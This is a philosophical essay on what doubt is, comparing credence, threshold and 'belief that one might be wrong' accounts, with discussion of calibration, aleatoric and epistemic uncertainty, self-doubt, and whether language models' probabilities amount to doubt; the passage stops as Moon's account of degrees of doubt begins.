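# Doubt, probabilistic uncertainty, and whether machines can doubt

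## What doubt, confidence and probability mean

Doubt is the state of mind of someone who does not consider a claim's truth settled. Philosophers have used it as a tool for centuries, but few have tried to define it exactly. The obvious definition is a lack of full confidence, though an ordinary case raises a problem for it. By that definition, someone who is 90 percent sure of a claim has a little doubt about it, and someone who is 40 percent sure has a lot.

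Moon (2018), in *The Nature of Doubt and a New Puzzle*, argues that a person can have no doubt about something without being fully confident of it. In the paper's example, a teacher walks into her classroom and, without reflecting on it, believes that the class clown is there. She has no doubt that he is there, and the possibility of a mistake has not occurred to her. Yet she is not as confident as a person can be. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey held that to give a claim a probability of 1 is to be ready to stake one's life on it for any petty benefit, and few teachers would do that in this case. Moon puts more weight on the simpler observation that her confidence could still rise, as it would if she looked again and called the roll, so it was not already at the maximum. If the boy then announces with a straight face that he is really the clown's twin brother from out of town, she may come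 to have a little doubt. Moon takes this doubt to be new rather than something she had all along.

If Moon has described the teacher correctly, doubt requires more than a lack of full confidence, though Moon found his audiences divided over how to handle the case. Philosophers have proposed several candidates for the extra ingredient, including a belief that one might be wrong, a state that halts action and starts inquiry, and an attitude toward an open question. The choice matters for animals and machines as well as for people. A language model computes probabilities at every step, so it may be doubting constantly if doubt is just a probability below 1. Otherwise, someone has to check whether the model also has the extra ingredient.

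### The senses of "doubt"

The English word "doubt" covers several states. Rosa's reference entry, *Doubt*, gives the example "Lena doubts that aliens exist", which means that Lena thinks, or leans toward thinking, that there are no aliens. "Shanti is in doubt about whether aliens exist" means that Shanti favors neither answer. Howard-Snyder (2013), on whom both Moon and Rosa draw, explains being in doubt in *Propositional Faith* as neither believing nor disbelieving a claim because the grounds on each side seem roughly equal. Ordinary speakers distinguish doubting a claim from being in doubt about it. A man who thinks that Sally will be late can correctly say that he doubts she will arrive on time, but it would be odd for him to say that he is in doubt about whether she will.

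Having doubts, in the plural, mostly means having reasons against something. Members of a committee can start to have doubts about a new policy and still think that, on balance, it is a good one. Howard-Snyder ties such doubts to apparent grounds for the opposite view. Moon thinks this is slightly too strong, and borrows an example in which someone sees widgets that look red, then learns that red lights are shining on them. She has lost her reason for thinking the widgets are red without gaining any reason to think they are some other color, and that is enough for a doubt. The plural can also count episodes, so a person with a single worry that comes back every night can truthfully complain of having had a lot of doubts lately.

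The weakest state is having some doubt. Fred can reasonably believe that it will rain tomorrow and have a little doubt that it will, but it sounds contradictory to say that he believes it will rain and doubts that it will. Moon's explanation is that doubt comes in degrees and that the verb "doubt" always marks a high degree. People say "I highly doubt it" but not "I lowly doubt it." Being in doubt about whether something is so marks a middling degree, and "some doubt" covers any amount.

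Rosa calls it incoherent to believe something while doubting it or being in doubt about it. Moon mostly agrees, accepting that belief clashes with both of those states and defending only the combination of belief with small amounts of doubt. Rosa also distinguishes incoherence from impossibility. If minds store information in fragments, a person can be in doubt about whether any English word ends in "mt" when solving a fill-in-the-blank puzzle, and believe that one does when asked about "dreamt."

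On Rosa's account, Descartes's method of doubt differs from real doubt in the way that supposing something for the sake of argument differs from believing it. Descartes could reason as if it were an open question whether there was a fire in his fireplace, without ever being undecided about it.

The disputes about confidence and machines depend on what it means to have "some doubt" and to be "in doubt whether" something is so. Doubting that something is so is close to disbelieving it, and having doubts is a matter of which reasons a person is considering.

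### Credence and calibration

The usual measure of confidence is a credence, a degree of belief from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a person who is 80 percent confident of something as having a credence of 0.8 in it. Credences show differences in confidence that are lost when we say only that someone believes something. In *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, a draft textbook chapter by Titelbaum, a physicist believes that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She bets her life on the brakes whenever she drives to work, but she would not bet it on fusion, because she has a lower credence in its viability.

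Most theorists hold that a rational person's credences obey the rules of probability. The rule that matters most here concerns a claim, *p*, and its denial:

credence in *p* + credence in not-*p* = 1

If the teacher's credence that the clown is present is 0.98, her credence that he is absent should be 0.02. One argument that the two should add up to 1 is based on betting. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 in *p* and 0.30 in not-*p*, which add up to 1.05. If she will pay for bets in proportion to her credences, she will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if *p* is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if *p* is false. Exactly one of the tickets will win, so she spends $105 to collect $100 and loses $5 whether or not *p* is true.

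As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, credence and betting are too loosely linked to support this argument. A person who hates the anxiety of gambling may be very confident of something and still sensibly refuse a cheap bet on it. Moon finds objections of this kind promising, which helps explain why he does not base the teacher's case on what she would bet her life on.

A numerical credence is also a model of a person's confidence, and people do not think in exact decimals. Sometimes a person can say only that they are more confident of one thing than of another, and sometimes they cannot make even that comparison. Titelbaum is more confident that human activity has warmed the planet than that it has not, and more confident that the Democrats will lose the next presidential election than that they will win, but may be unable to compare confidence about the climate with confidence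 about the election.

Where a person or system does have a probability for a claim, and that probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, the state is probabilistic uncertainty. It covers 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98 alike. (There are also second-order probabilities, which are probabilities about probabilities, such as how likely it is that a coin's chance of heads is 0.5.)

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the rate of being right. If a forecaster announces an 80 percent chance of rain on each of a hundred days and it rains on 80 of them, she is well calibrated at that level. If it rains on only 50, she is overconfident. Calibration is a property of a set of judgments, so a single forecast cannot show it. It can also be easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces 30 percent every morning will be almost perfectly calibrated in the long run,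 but her forecasts won't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A printed table of rainfall frequencies would be equally well calibrated, so something can be well calibrated without having doubts.

### Four ways of lacking an answer

Suppose that the class clown really does have a twin brother and the teacher does not know it. Her ignorance is compatible with almost any other state of mind. The question may never have occurred to her, in which case she has no belief or credence about it. Moon's example of this is actualism, a philosophical thesis that most adults have never considered. Or she may be ignorant but confident. If a colleague once told her that the boy is an only child and she believed it, she has a confident false belief and still does not know about the twin.

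When the question comes up, she reckons that twins are rare and gives a credence of 0.02 to his having one. This is probabilistic uncertainty, but she is not neutral, because she thinks he has no twin and would be surprised to meet one.

Suspended judgment is neutral. Suppose one pupil has sworn to her that the twin exists and another has sworn that the clown made him up. She has thought it over and takes neither side. If she had never considered the question, she would not have suspended judgment on it. Rosa finds the same requirement in being in doubt. It sounds wrong to say that a woman is in doubt about whether a suspect is guilty if she has not thought about it. Belief has no such requirement, because people believe many things they have never considered. Rosa raises the possibility that being in doubt is the same as the neutral stance that epistemologists list beside belief and disbelief,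 but leaves it undecided.

Awareness of ignorance is a thought about oneself. The teacher represents herself as not knowing whether the boy has a twin. She might think this while suspending judgment, or while her credence is 0.02, in which case she very much doubts that there is a twin but admits that she doesn't know. The classic case is Socrates, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, was confident that he did not know the answers to his most important questions. He could consistently be sure of his own ignorance and unsure of any particular account of piety or justice. Whether doubt always requires this kind of self-monitoring, which psychologists call metacognition, is a separate dispute.

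Uncertain information is also different from an uncertain mind. Rosa (2026), in *Can machines be uncertain?*, calls the first epistemic uncertainty and the second subjective uncertainty, and either can occur without the other. A man may be completely sure that there are intelligent aliens on some distant planet even though his evidence leaves the question open. He may also be unsure that he is capable of learning Italian despite having conclusive evidence that he is. The two can also differ in a machine. Rosa imagines a neural network that learns to sort product reviews into sincere and sarcastic from examples labeled by people. The labelers disagree about reviews containing "Thanks a lot," so the data are inconclusive, but the network may still classify such a review as sincere and show no sign of the disagreement in its output.

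### Attitudes and functional roles

To call the network itself uncertain, and not just its data, is to credit it with something like an attitude. Philosophers speak of propositional attitudes. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, something that can be true or false, and a propositional attitude is a mental state directed at one. The physicist can believe that fusion is viable, hope that it is, or fear that it is. Having a credence of 0.9 that it is viable is a propositional attitude too. (Wondering seems to be directed at a question instead, and some philosophers think that doubt is as well.)

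Most arguments about whether machines have attitudes assume some form of functionalism, a view associated with David Lewis and Hilary Putnam. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a hope because of what typically causes it and what it typically causes, regardless of what the thing that has it is made of. Rosa applies this to confidence using Jerry Fodor's requirement that mental states have the right causal powers. A diagnostic program might store the claim that a patient has a certain disease together with the number 0.9, but storing the number does not by itself make the program uncertain. If a doctor asks how likely the patient is to be free of the disease, the stored 0.9 should lead the program to answer 0.1. If it answers 1 instead, the stored number lacks the causal powers that confidence requires.

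Functionalists can still disagree about which causes and effects belong to doubt, such as hedging one's statements, hesitating, or looking for more evidence. A philosopher who thinks doubt has to be felt will not accept any functional role as sufficient. Rosa sets consciousness aside, citing David Chalmers's remark that the question of machine attitudes becomes tractable only if nobody makes consciousness a precondition for having them.

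### Where to look in a language model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes what might come next. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network turns the tokens of the text so far into successive layers of numbers, called activations, and ends with one score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then converts the scores into probabilities:

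P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, and *T* is a setting called the temperature. The resulting probabilities add up to 1 and together form the next-token distribution.

Suppose a model with a vocabulary of only three tokens is given the text "The capital of Australia is". At a temperature of 1, it might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.7, "Sydney" 0.2 and "Melbourne" 0.1. In sampling, the program draws a token at random with those odds, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text until it draws a token that marks the end. Over many runs, it would continue with "Canberra" about seven times in ten. At a temperature of 0.5, the same network scores yield probabilities of roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, so the wrong cities become rare. Some of the variety in a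 model's answers therefore comes from a setting that an operator chooses.

Someone might look for uncertainty in such a system in three places. One is the output probabilities, the 0.7 and the 0.2. These are probabilities that a certain token comes next, not that Canberra is the capital. A model with a larger vocabulary might split its probability between "Canberra" and "the," where "the" leads on to "the city of Canberra." The 0.7 would then drop although the answer was the same.

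Another place to look is the model's internal activations. Researchers can record these while the model works and test whether some pattern in them differs between questions it gets right and questions it gets wrong, whatever words it produces.

The last is the wording of the text. A model may write that it thinks the capital is Canberra but is not certain, or it may abstain, either by declining to answer or by stating that it does not know. The wording can easily fail to match the probabilities. With the distribution above, one run in five will continue with "Sydney," and the sentence may contain no hedge. A hedge is also made of tokens, and a model can give each token of "I am not certain" a probability close to 1.

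## Doubt as less than full confidence

The simplest theory of doubt identifies it with a credence below 1. On this credence account, a person has some doubt about a claim exactly when she has some attitude toward it and is less than fully confident that it is true. Without the attitude requirement, she would count as doubting every claim she had never considered.

Moon rejects the account because of the teacher's case, but he also gives good evidence for it. Someone who says "I'm not completely confident that it will rain, but I have no doubt that it will" seems to contradict herself. The account would explain this, since it equates lacking complete confidence with having some doubt. Earl Conee objected that "completely confident" may not mean the highest possible degree of confidence. Moon replied that the sentence sounds just as inconsistent if it begins "I have less than the highest degree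 of confidence" instead.

Moon also defends the account against a baseball example. Danny says he has no doubt that someone will hit a home run next season, then reflects that the objective probability is very slightly less than 1. He now seems to have no doubt but less than full confidence. Moon thinks Danny was fully confident until he considered the probability, and then became very slightly less confident and acquired a tiny doubt. If human minds can't have a credence as precise as 0.999999999, his confidence never dropped and he still has no doubt.

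The account also gives doubt a natural scale:

degree of doubt about *p* = 1 − credence in *p*

On this view, a person's degree of doubt about *p* is how far her credence in *p* falls short of full confidence. If her credences obey the rules of probability, this equals her credence in not-*p*. Doubting that *p* is then a high degree of doubt, being in doubt about whether *p* is a middling one, and having a little doubt is a low one.

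Because doubt is a probability on this view, the rules of probability determine how it should change. Suppose a man's doubt that Sally will arrive on time is 0.4. A colleague who predicts correctly nine times in ten, whether Sally turns out to be on time or late, says she will be on time. This multiplies the odds that she will be on time, initially 0.6 to 0.4, by nine, so his doubt should fall to about 0.07.

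### Lee's threshold account

If every credence below 1 involves doubt, belief must be compatible with doubt, or people would believe almost nothing. Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Belief, Doubt, and Confidence* (2014), examines the "Threshold View", which allows for both. On this view, to believe something is to have a high degree of confidence in it. If the threshold is 0.95, for example, a person with a credence of 0.97 believes the claim and has a doubt of 0.03 about it.

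Lee begins with belief. On his view, a person believes something if she has enough of the dispositions typical of believers, or if a representation in her mind does enough of what beliefs typically do. "Enough" is vague, so there are borderline cases of belief. He then gives a related account of doubt and extends it to confidence, whereas the credence account starts with confidence and defines doubt in terms of it.

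Many philosophers resist the Threshold View, partly because of lottery cases. If a thousand tickets are on sale and exactly one will win, a rational person has a credence of 0.999 that any given ticket will lose. On the Threshold View, she therefore believes of each ticket that it will lose, and she also believes that one will win. These beliefs cannot all be true, and she holds most of them on purely statistical evidence. Critics deny that such beliefs can all be rational. Many critics also hold that a person should withhold belief when a mistake would be serious enough, however strong her evidence.

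Lee thinks the main arguments for these claims fail, but he still tentatively rejects the Threshold View because of his own accounts of belief and confidence. He concludes that a similar view, which he calls the "Moderate Threshold Account", is probably true. That account arguably has much the same consequences for lotteries and statistical evidence.

Other theorists question whether confidence is the right thing to put a threshold on. Silva, in *On Believing and Being Convinced*, reduces doubting, believing and being certain to thresholds of conviction. He understands conviction as a disposition to rely on a claim, which comes in degrees. Someone who is 0.999 confident that her lottery ticket will lose may still be unwilling to rely on that by throwing the ticket away. *In the Space of Reasonable Doubt* (2019) contains the more general objection that degrees of belief and a probability threshold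 cannot by themselves account for reasonable doubt.

### What a single number leaves out

A person can have a credence of 0.5 because she knows a lot or because she knows nothing. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare tossing a coin with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but she could settle the question about the word by opening a dictionary. (It means "head".)

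The same difference can arise with two coins. Suppose a woman knows nothing about the bias of one coin and has excellent evidence that another is nearly fair. Statisticians often represent such opinions with a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible chances of heads whose shape depends on two parameters, *a* and *b*. Her credence in heads on the next toss is *a* / (*a* + *b*). Each head she sees adds 1 to *a*, and each tail adds 1 to *b*.

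For the unknown coin she might start with Beta(1,1), which is flat, so every chance of heads is equally probable. For the nearly fair coin she might start with Beta(100,100), which peaks sharply at 0.5. After three heads in a row, these become Beta(4,1) and Beta(103,100).

| | Unknown coin | Nearly fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in heads on the next toss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same credence after she sees three heads | 0.80 | 0.51 |
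| Initial credence that the first three tosses will all be heads | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Initial credence that the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.20 | over 0.99 |

Suppose a woman has two coins and knows much more about one, which is nearly fair, than about the other. On the credence account, which treats doubt as less than full confidence, she starts with the same doubt about each coin landing heads. Critics object that this leaves out how much more she knows about the nearly fair coin.

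A probabilist can reply that the objection considers only one of her credences. The coins differ in her second-order probabilities, which are in the bottom row of the table. Her doubt that the chance of heads is near one half is 0.8 for the unknown coin and almost zero for the other. The credence account can describe this difference as doubt about another claim. Even without second-order probabilities, her credences about runs of several tosses distinguish the coins. This seems to me a good answer to the objection as it applies to doubt, because a person's doubt about a single toss doesn't have to reflect everything she knows.

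It is less clear that a flat curve is the right way to represent knowing nothing. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, point out that a distribution that is flat over one quantity will usually not be flat over another. If the woman knows nothing about the coin's chance of heads, she presumably also knows nothing about the chance of two heads in a row, which is the square of the first chance. But a flat distribution over the first chance gives her a credence of 0.5 that the second is below 0.25, which is a definite opinion based on no knowledge.

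Some theorists therefore represent ignorance with a set of credences instead of one. The woman's credences in heads might range from 0.1 to 0.9 for the unknown coin but stay close to 0.5 for the other. Her degree of doubt then becomes a range too. She doesn't have to invent an opinion, but a set can be too wide to learn from. If she starts with every possible Beta distribution, her credences in heads will still range from near 0 to near 1 after three hundred heads in a row. However long the run, some distributions in the set favor tails so strongly that it barely changes them.

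### Separating chance from ignorance

Researchers in machine learning often want a measure of how much uncertainty comes from ignorance. They call this part epistemic uncertainty and the part that comes from chance aleatoric uncertainty. (Rosa uses "epistemic uncertainty" differently, for inconclusive information.) The usual measure begins with entropy. For a distribution that gives the possible outcomes the probabilities θ₁, θ₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is:

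S(θ) = −Σₖ θₖ log₂ θₖ

For two outcomes, entropy is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. Now suppose that a person is unsure which of several hypotheses is true, and that each hypothesis gives its own probabilities for the outcome. Her total uncertainty is the entropy of her averaged prediction, and it divides into two parts:

total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

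Expected entropy is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if a person learned which hypothesis was true, so it measures chance. Mutual information is how much of their uncertainty they could expect to lose by learning this, so it measures ignorance.

Her guess about "kichwa" averages two equally likely hypotheses, one that gives "head" a probability of 1 and one that gives it 0. The averaged prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each hypothesis alone has an entropy of 0, so the expected entropy is 0 and the whole bit comes from ignorance. With a coin she knows to be fair, there is only one hypothesis, which gives heads a probability of 0.5. The total entropy is still 1 bit, but the expected entropy is also 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty comes from chance.

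The results are less intuitive for the unknown coin. A flat distribution over its bias gives an expected entropy of about 0.72 bits and only 0.28 bits of mutual information. The formula therefore attributes most of the uncertainty to chance, even though she can't rule out that the coin has two heads. (For the nearly fair coin, ignorance contributes about 0.004 bits.) Hofman and colleagues cite an earlier criticism by Wimmer and colleagues that these measures behave counterintuitively, and they trace much of the trouble to averaging over the learner's beliefs. Sets of credences do not yet offer a clean replacement because, according to Hofman and colleagues, nobody has found a fully satisfactory way to divide a set's total uncertainty into the two parts.

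Some Bayesians doubt that the distinction is needed. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge, the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who has to decide immediately. A woman who must bet $10 at even odds on the coin or on the Swahili word has no reason to prefer either. But people can often postpone a decision or look for information first. If she has a dictionary, she can look up the word before betting and be sure of winning $10, but she can't look up how the coin will land.

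I think uncertainty from chance can be doubt, as uncertainty from ignorance can. A woman who knows the exact odds of a fair lottery is uncertain only because of chance, but she can still have a tiny doubt that her ticket will lose, and she may keep the ticket for that reason. The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is more useful for judging whether someone in doubt should look for more evidence than for deciding whether she is in doubt.

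### Doubting one's own judgment

People can doubt themselves as well as particular claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-doubt describes a witness who saw a murder at close range and is confident that the murderer is number three in the line-up. She then learns that eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident, especially if they were under stress.

Her state is difficult to represent with credences alone. Suppose she knows exactly what her credences are and has a credence above 0.99 that it was number three. If she thinks there is more than a 5 percent chance that this is one of her confident mistakes, she must also think there is more than a 5 percent chance that it was not number three. Her credence that it was number three would then have to be below 0.95, which contradicts the credence she started with.

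Roush, in *Second Guessing*, avoids this problem by comparing a person's credence with an objective probability. Her framework uses a calibration curve, which gives the objective probability that a claim *q* is true when the person has a credence of *x* in it:

PR(*q* | P(*q*) = *x*) = *y*

P stands for the person's own credences and PR for objective probability. If *y* equals *x* at every level of confidence, the person is perfectly calibrated about *q*. The witness is in a state of self-doubt if all of the following hold:

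P(*q*) = 0.99

P(P(*q*) = 0.99) is close to 1

P(PR(*q* | P(*q*) = 0.99) = 0.70) ≥ 0.5

She is 99 percent confident, knows that she is, and thinks it at least as likely as not that such confidence is right only 70 percent of the time. These attitudes are consistent as long as she is not absolutely certain of both her credence and her reliability, because the rules of probability alone do not determine how credences should relate to objective probabilities.

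Roush gets from this state to a new credence by using David Lewis's Principal Principle, which holds that a person's credence in a claim should match what she takes its objective chance to be. If the witness accepts that her credence is *x*, and that the objective probability of *q* when her credence is *x* is *y*, she can conclude that the objective probability of *q* is *y*. So her credence should satisfy:

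P(*q* | P(*q*) = *x* and PR(*q* | P(*q*) = *x*) = *y*) = *y*

When she becomes convinced of the 70 percent figure, her confidence that it was number three should therefore fall from 0.99 to 0.70, and her doubt should rise from 0.01 to 0.30.

The 70 percent is only an illustration. Wixted and Wells (2017) report that identifications made with high confidence are remarkably accurate under good testing conditions but much less reliable when, for instance, the police use an unfair line-up. A real witness would need a figure for her own circumstances, and would probably be unsure of it. *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush 2017) extends the method to uncertain evidence about one's reliability. In a simple case, a witness who gives a 60 percent probability to the 70 percent figure and 40 percent to being perfectly calibrated should take the weighted average of the two resulting confidences, about 82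 percent.

The witness begins to doubt her judgment when she hears about overconfident witnesses, before she lowers her credence from 0.99 to 0.70, so doubting is not just the change in credence. While her credence is still 0.99, the credence account implies that she has almost no doubt that it was number three. A defender can say that she has plenty of doubt about something else, namely whether her confidence is reliable. After she moves to 0.70, her confidence no longer conflicts with that doubt, and she may feel quite settled even though her doubt about number three is now much larger.

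Self-doubt in Roush's sense can even make someone more confident. If a witness with a credence of 0.70 learns that she is right 90 percent of the time when she has that credence, she should raise it to 0.90.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the conflict always has to be resolved. Roush's equation requires a rational person to adjust her credence to fit her estimate of her reliability. *Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Dorst 2018) argues that rational people are often uncertain what opinions they should have, and denies that their opinions about the world must fit their opinions about those opinions.

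In *Deferring to Doubt*, Schoenfield (2022) describes doubting a belief as an activity in which a person sets the belief aside and examines how things look without it. Sometimes she then abandons the belief, and sometimes she keeps it even though she sees that, from that perspective, she should abandon it. A witness could doubt a belief in this way and end with the same credence of 0.99 she started with, so someone who knew only her credences before and after could not tell that she had doubted anything.

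The credence theorist can reply that such an exercise resembles Descartes's method of doubt more than real doubt. That seems right when the person's confidence never wavers. But a credence theorist who gives this reply concedes that Roush's equations describe a conflict and its rational resolution, and leave out what the person does in between. The equations also apply to ideal reasoners, while an actual witness may doubt herself for weeks without arriving at 0.70 or any other number.

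### Whether people have credences

The credence account also depends on people having something like credences. Philosophers often assume that a person has a stable degree of belief in a claim and uses it whenever a decision depends on that claim. Aaron Norby calls this the storage hypothesis and argues against it in "Uncertainty Without All the Doubt" (2015). His evidence is that people's apparent degrees of belief vary systematically because of how they recall things from memory. A person may treat the same possibility as more or less likely depending on the context in which she recalls it.

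Norby proposes a filter theory instead. People store representations, which he calls proto-credences, of the possibilities they think might be actual. When they face a decision, automatic and largely unconscious processes select some of these possibilities, and they assign likelihoods only after this selection. Someone planning a drive might think only of traffic and treat her arrival as very likely. If a friend has just mentioned a breakdown, engine trouble also passes the filter, and she gives the same arrival a lower probability.

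This would make the credence account harder to apply, because there might be no fact about how much doubt the driver had before anyone asked. Some doubts do seem to persist when a person isn't thinking about them. Moon gives the example of a theist who considers an argument from evil and comes to have some doubt that God exists. Later in the day the doubt may be only in the back of her mind, but she still has it.

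Keith Frankish, a commentator in the symposium, thought he and Norby agreed that people have some kind of stable implicit credence. On his reading, the unstable part is explicit credence, the degree of belief a person arrives at when she considers a question. That would leave room for the theist's background doubt. Frankish also asked how Norby's argument was supposed to apply to interpretivism, the view that a person's credences are whichever make the best sense of her choices. An interpreter looks for a stable set of attitudes from the start and does not need to find a number stored in anyone's memory.

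Goodman, in *Degrees of confidence are not subjective probabilities*, accepts that people's opinions can be modeled with probabilities but denies that ordinary talk about confidence refers to those probabilities. Suppose Petra, Quinn and Rita are about to race, and Carl, a track coach, thinks that Petra will win. It makes sense to ask how likely Carl thinks it is that Quinn will win, but it is strange to ask how confident he is that she will, because he thinks she won't. Goodman concludes that people have degrees of confidence only in claims they think are true.

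Goodman gives another example about combining claims. Juan thinks it 90 percent likely that he weighs at least 75 kilograms and 90 percent likely that he weighs at most 77. The probability that both are true is 80 percent. If being confident of a claim means assigning it a probability of at least 85 percent, Juan is confident of each claim but not that his weight is between 75 and 77 kilograms. Most of the speakers Goodman consulted found that combination unacceptable.

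On Goodman's own theory, a person's confidence in a claim depends on a question and on how she ranks its answers. She starts with the answer she thinks most likely and keeps adding the next most likely for as long as the claim is true in all of them. Her confidence is the total probability of the answers included. Suppose Ann will toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and the question is how many tosses that will take. The probability that it will not take exactly two is 0.75. But a person's confidence in this claim is only 0.5, because the most likely answer is one toss, with a probability of 0.5, and the next most likely is two, which would make the claim false.

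Goodman acknowledges that "How confident are you that it's Madrid or Barcelona?" and "How likely do you think it is?" are very hard to tell apart when someone has just offered that answer. Equating confidence with probability explains this more simply than his theory does, since his theory requires an additional hypothesis about which question is relevant in a conversation. He also says that thinking of confidence as probability has become second nature for some people, and that not everyone shares the intuitions behind his examples.

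Even if Goodman is right about "confident", we can keep the credence account by explaining doubt in terms of probability instead. Carl doubts that Quinn will win. On Goodman's theory, a low degree of ordinary confidence can't explain this doubt, but the low probability Carl assigns to Quinn's winning can. The change weakens the argument from "I'm not completely confident, but I have no doubt", since that sentence is about confidence. However, "There's a small chance that it won't rain, but I have no doubt that it will" is about probability and sounds nearly as bad.

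### What a machine would need

A machine could satisfy the credence account without having feelings or a concept of doubt. It would need a state that is directed at a claim, has a probability below 1, and affects its other states and its behavior the way confidence does. If Norby is right about people, the machine could work out a probability when a question came up instead of storing a fixed one.

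Hofman and colleagues distinguish learning systems by how they represent uncertainty. A deterministic system gives each input a label, such as "sincere" or "sarcastic" for a product review, and represents no uncertainty. A probabilistic system might give "sincere" a probability of 0.9. If that number plays the right role, the system has a doubt of 0.1 that the review is sincere. But it relies on a single hypothesis about how to classify reviews and represents no uncertainty about that hypothesis. It would need something more, such as a distribution over hypotheses or a set of them, to distinguish an ambiguous review from one of a kind it has rarely encountered.

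To doubt itself in Roush's sense, a machine would have to represent its own credences and how reliable it is at each level of confidence. A weather program might keep a log of its forecasts, find that it rains only 70 percent of the time when it forecasts a 90 percent chance, and start forecasting 70 percent instead. It would then have made the same correction as the witness. But something can be well calibrated without having doubts, so whether the program doubted itself depends on whether its numbers were credences. The same question arises for a language model's output probabilities.

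## Doubt as the belief that one might be wrong

The teacher in Moon's example believes without any doubt that the class clown is in the room, although she could be more confident of it. Moon uses her case to construct a puzzle and offers his theory of doubt as the solution.

### Three statements that cannot all be true

The puzzle consists of three statements that each seem plausible:

- People hold many ordinary, unreflective beliefs without any doubt.
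- Anyone who has an attitude toward a claim, and is less than fully confident of it, has some doubt about it.
- People hold those same unreflective beliefs with less than full confidence.

If less than full confidence always involves some doubt, then the teacher has some doubt that the clown is there. But she was supposed to have none, so at least one of the statements is false, unless a word changes meaning between them. There are therefore four ways to resolve the contradiction.

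Moon first considers the possibility that a word changes its meaning. "Bank", for example, can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. Linguists test for this kind of ambiguity by using a word once in both senses. "Bill waded in, and withdrew money from, the bank" sounds ridiculous, which suggests that "bank" has two meanings. Moon knows of no test that gives a similar result for "doubt", "belief" or "confidence".

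Some of Moon's critics still think that "doubt" has two meanings, and that the teacher has doubt only in the sense of having an attitude toward a claim without full confidence. Moon compares this with a bad reply to Edmund Gettier, who argued in 1963 that knowledge is more than justified true belief. In one of Gettier's cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and by luck he has ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is true and justified, but it does not seem to be knowledge. Someone could insist that "knows" has a second meaning on which Smith does know, but they would only be refusing to accept a counterexample. Moon thinks his critics make the same mistake. The comparison is not quite fair, because Gettier persuaded most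 philosophers, while Moon's audiences disagreed about how to solve his puzzle.

Moon rejects the reply that the teacher has a little doubt, which people ignore when they describe her. Someone who has finished a glass of lemonade can properly say that there is none left even if a few drops remain, but it would be false to say that there is absolutely and literally none. Moon thinks it still seems true that the teacher has absolutely and literally no doubt. He also rejects the idea that her doubt is unconscious, because the doubt she would have after hearing about a twin seems to be new.

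A critic could instead claim that the teacher is fully confident. Roger Clarke and Daniel Greco have argued that, given certain assumptions, believing something is just having a credence of 1 in it. Moon replies that Greco, and apparently Clarke, use "belief" in a technical sense, and that Clarke does not take a credence of 1 to imply certainty. Neither gives a reason to deny that the teacher's confidence could rise.

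Moon therefore rejects the statement that less than full confidence always involves doubt. His first analysis replaces it with this:

A person has some doubt that *p* if and only if she believes that not-*p* is possible.

The teacher has not formed the belief that the clown might be absent, so she has no doubt, whatever her level of confidence. The analysis also explains why it sounds contradictory to say "I'm not completely confident, but I have no doubt". Someone who says this has thought about her own confidence, and an ordinary person who notices that she is not completely confident will also believe that she might be wrong. If this explanation is correct, the contradiction should disappear when someone else describes an unreflective person, and Moon thinks it does. An observer can truly say that the teacher is not completely confident that the clown is there but has no doubt that he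 is.

### What "possible" means

The relevant kind of possibility is epistemic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* explains it as what may be true given constraints involving knowledge, justification or rationality. In Moon's example, a man leaving home thinks he might have left the stove on, so he goes back to check. He would have no reason to worry if he thought only that the stove could have been on had things gone differently.

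Epistemic possibility depends on a person's information. It may be possible for the man that the stove is on, but not for Sean, who is still in the house. Even a mathematical falsehood can be possible in this sense. It is possible for Adam that 26 × 23 is not 598, but not for Dainis, who has checked with a calculator.

Moon offers two rough definitions without committing himself to either. On the first, a claim is epistemically possible for someone if what she knows does not rule it out in a way that is obvious to her. The second is the same, but with her evidence in place of what she knows. Weatherson and Egan, in *Epistemic Modals and Epistemic Modality*, discuss a simpler definition, on which a possibility is epistemic if we do not know that it does not obtain. They call it problematic, partly because it is unclear what the possibilities are supposed to be. The arithmetic example shows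 the difficulty, since there is no way the world could have been in which 26 × 23 is not 598.

On either of Moon's definitions, it may well be possible for the teacher that the clown is absent, because nothing she knows obviously rules out a twin. She lacks doubt because she does not believe this is possible.

"I might be wrong" only loosely expresses the belief Moon has in mind. Strictly, the teacher's thought would be that the clown might not be there. That is a thought about the clown, so she does not need the concepts of truth and falsity to have it. She also does not need to wonder whether her opinion is justified, which is a separate kind of doubt. Alexander, in *The Problem of Respecting Higher-Order Doubt*, describes a juror with this second kind of doubt, who cannot tell whether the evidence justifies believing that the defendant is guilty or only withholding belief. Alexander argues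 that a person with good grounds for such a doubt is not justified in believing the claim, disbelieving it or even withholding belief, and that the best he can do is have no attitude toward it. Ordinary doubt about the defendant's guilt does not cause this problem, because the juror can always respond by withholding belief.

Moon extends his analysis to degrees of doubt:

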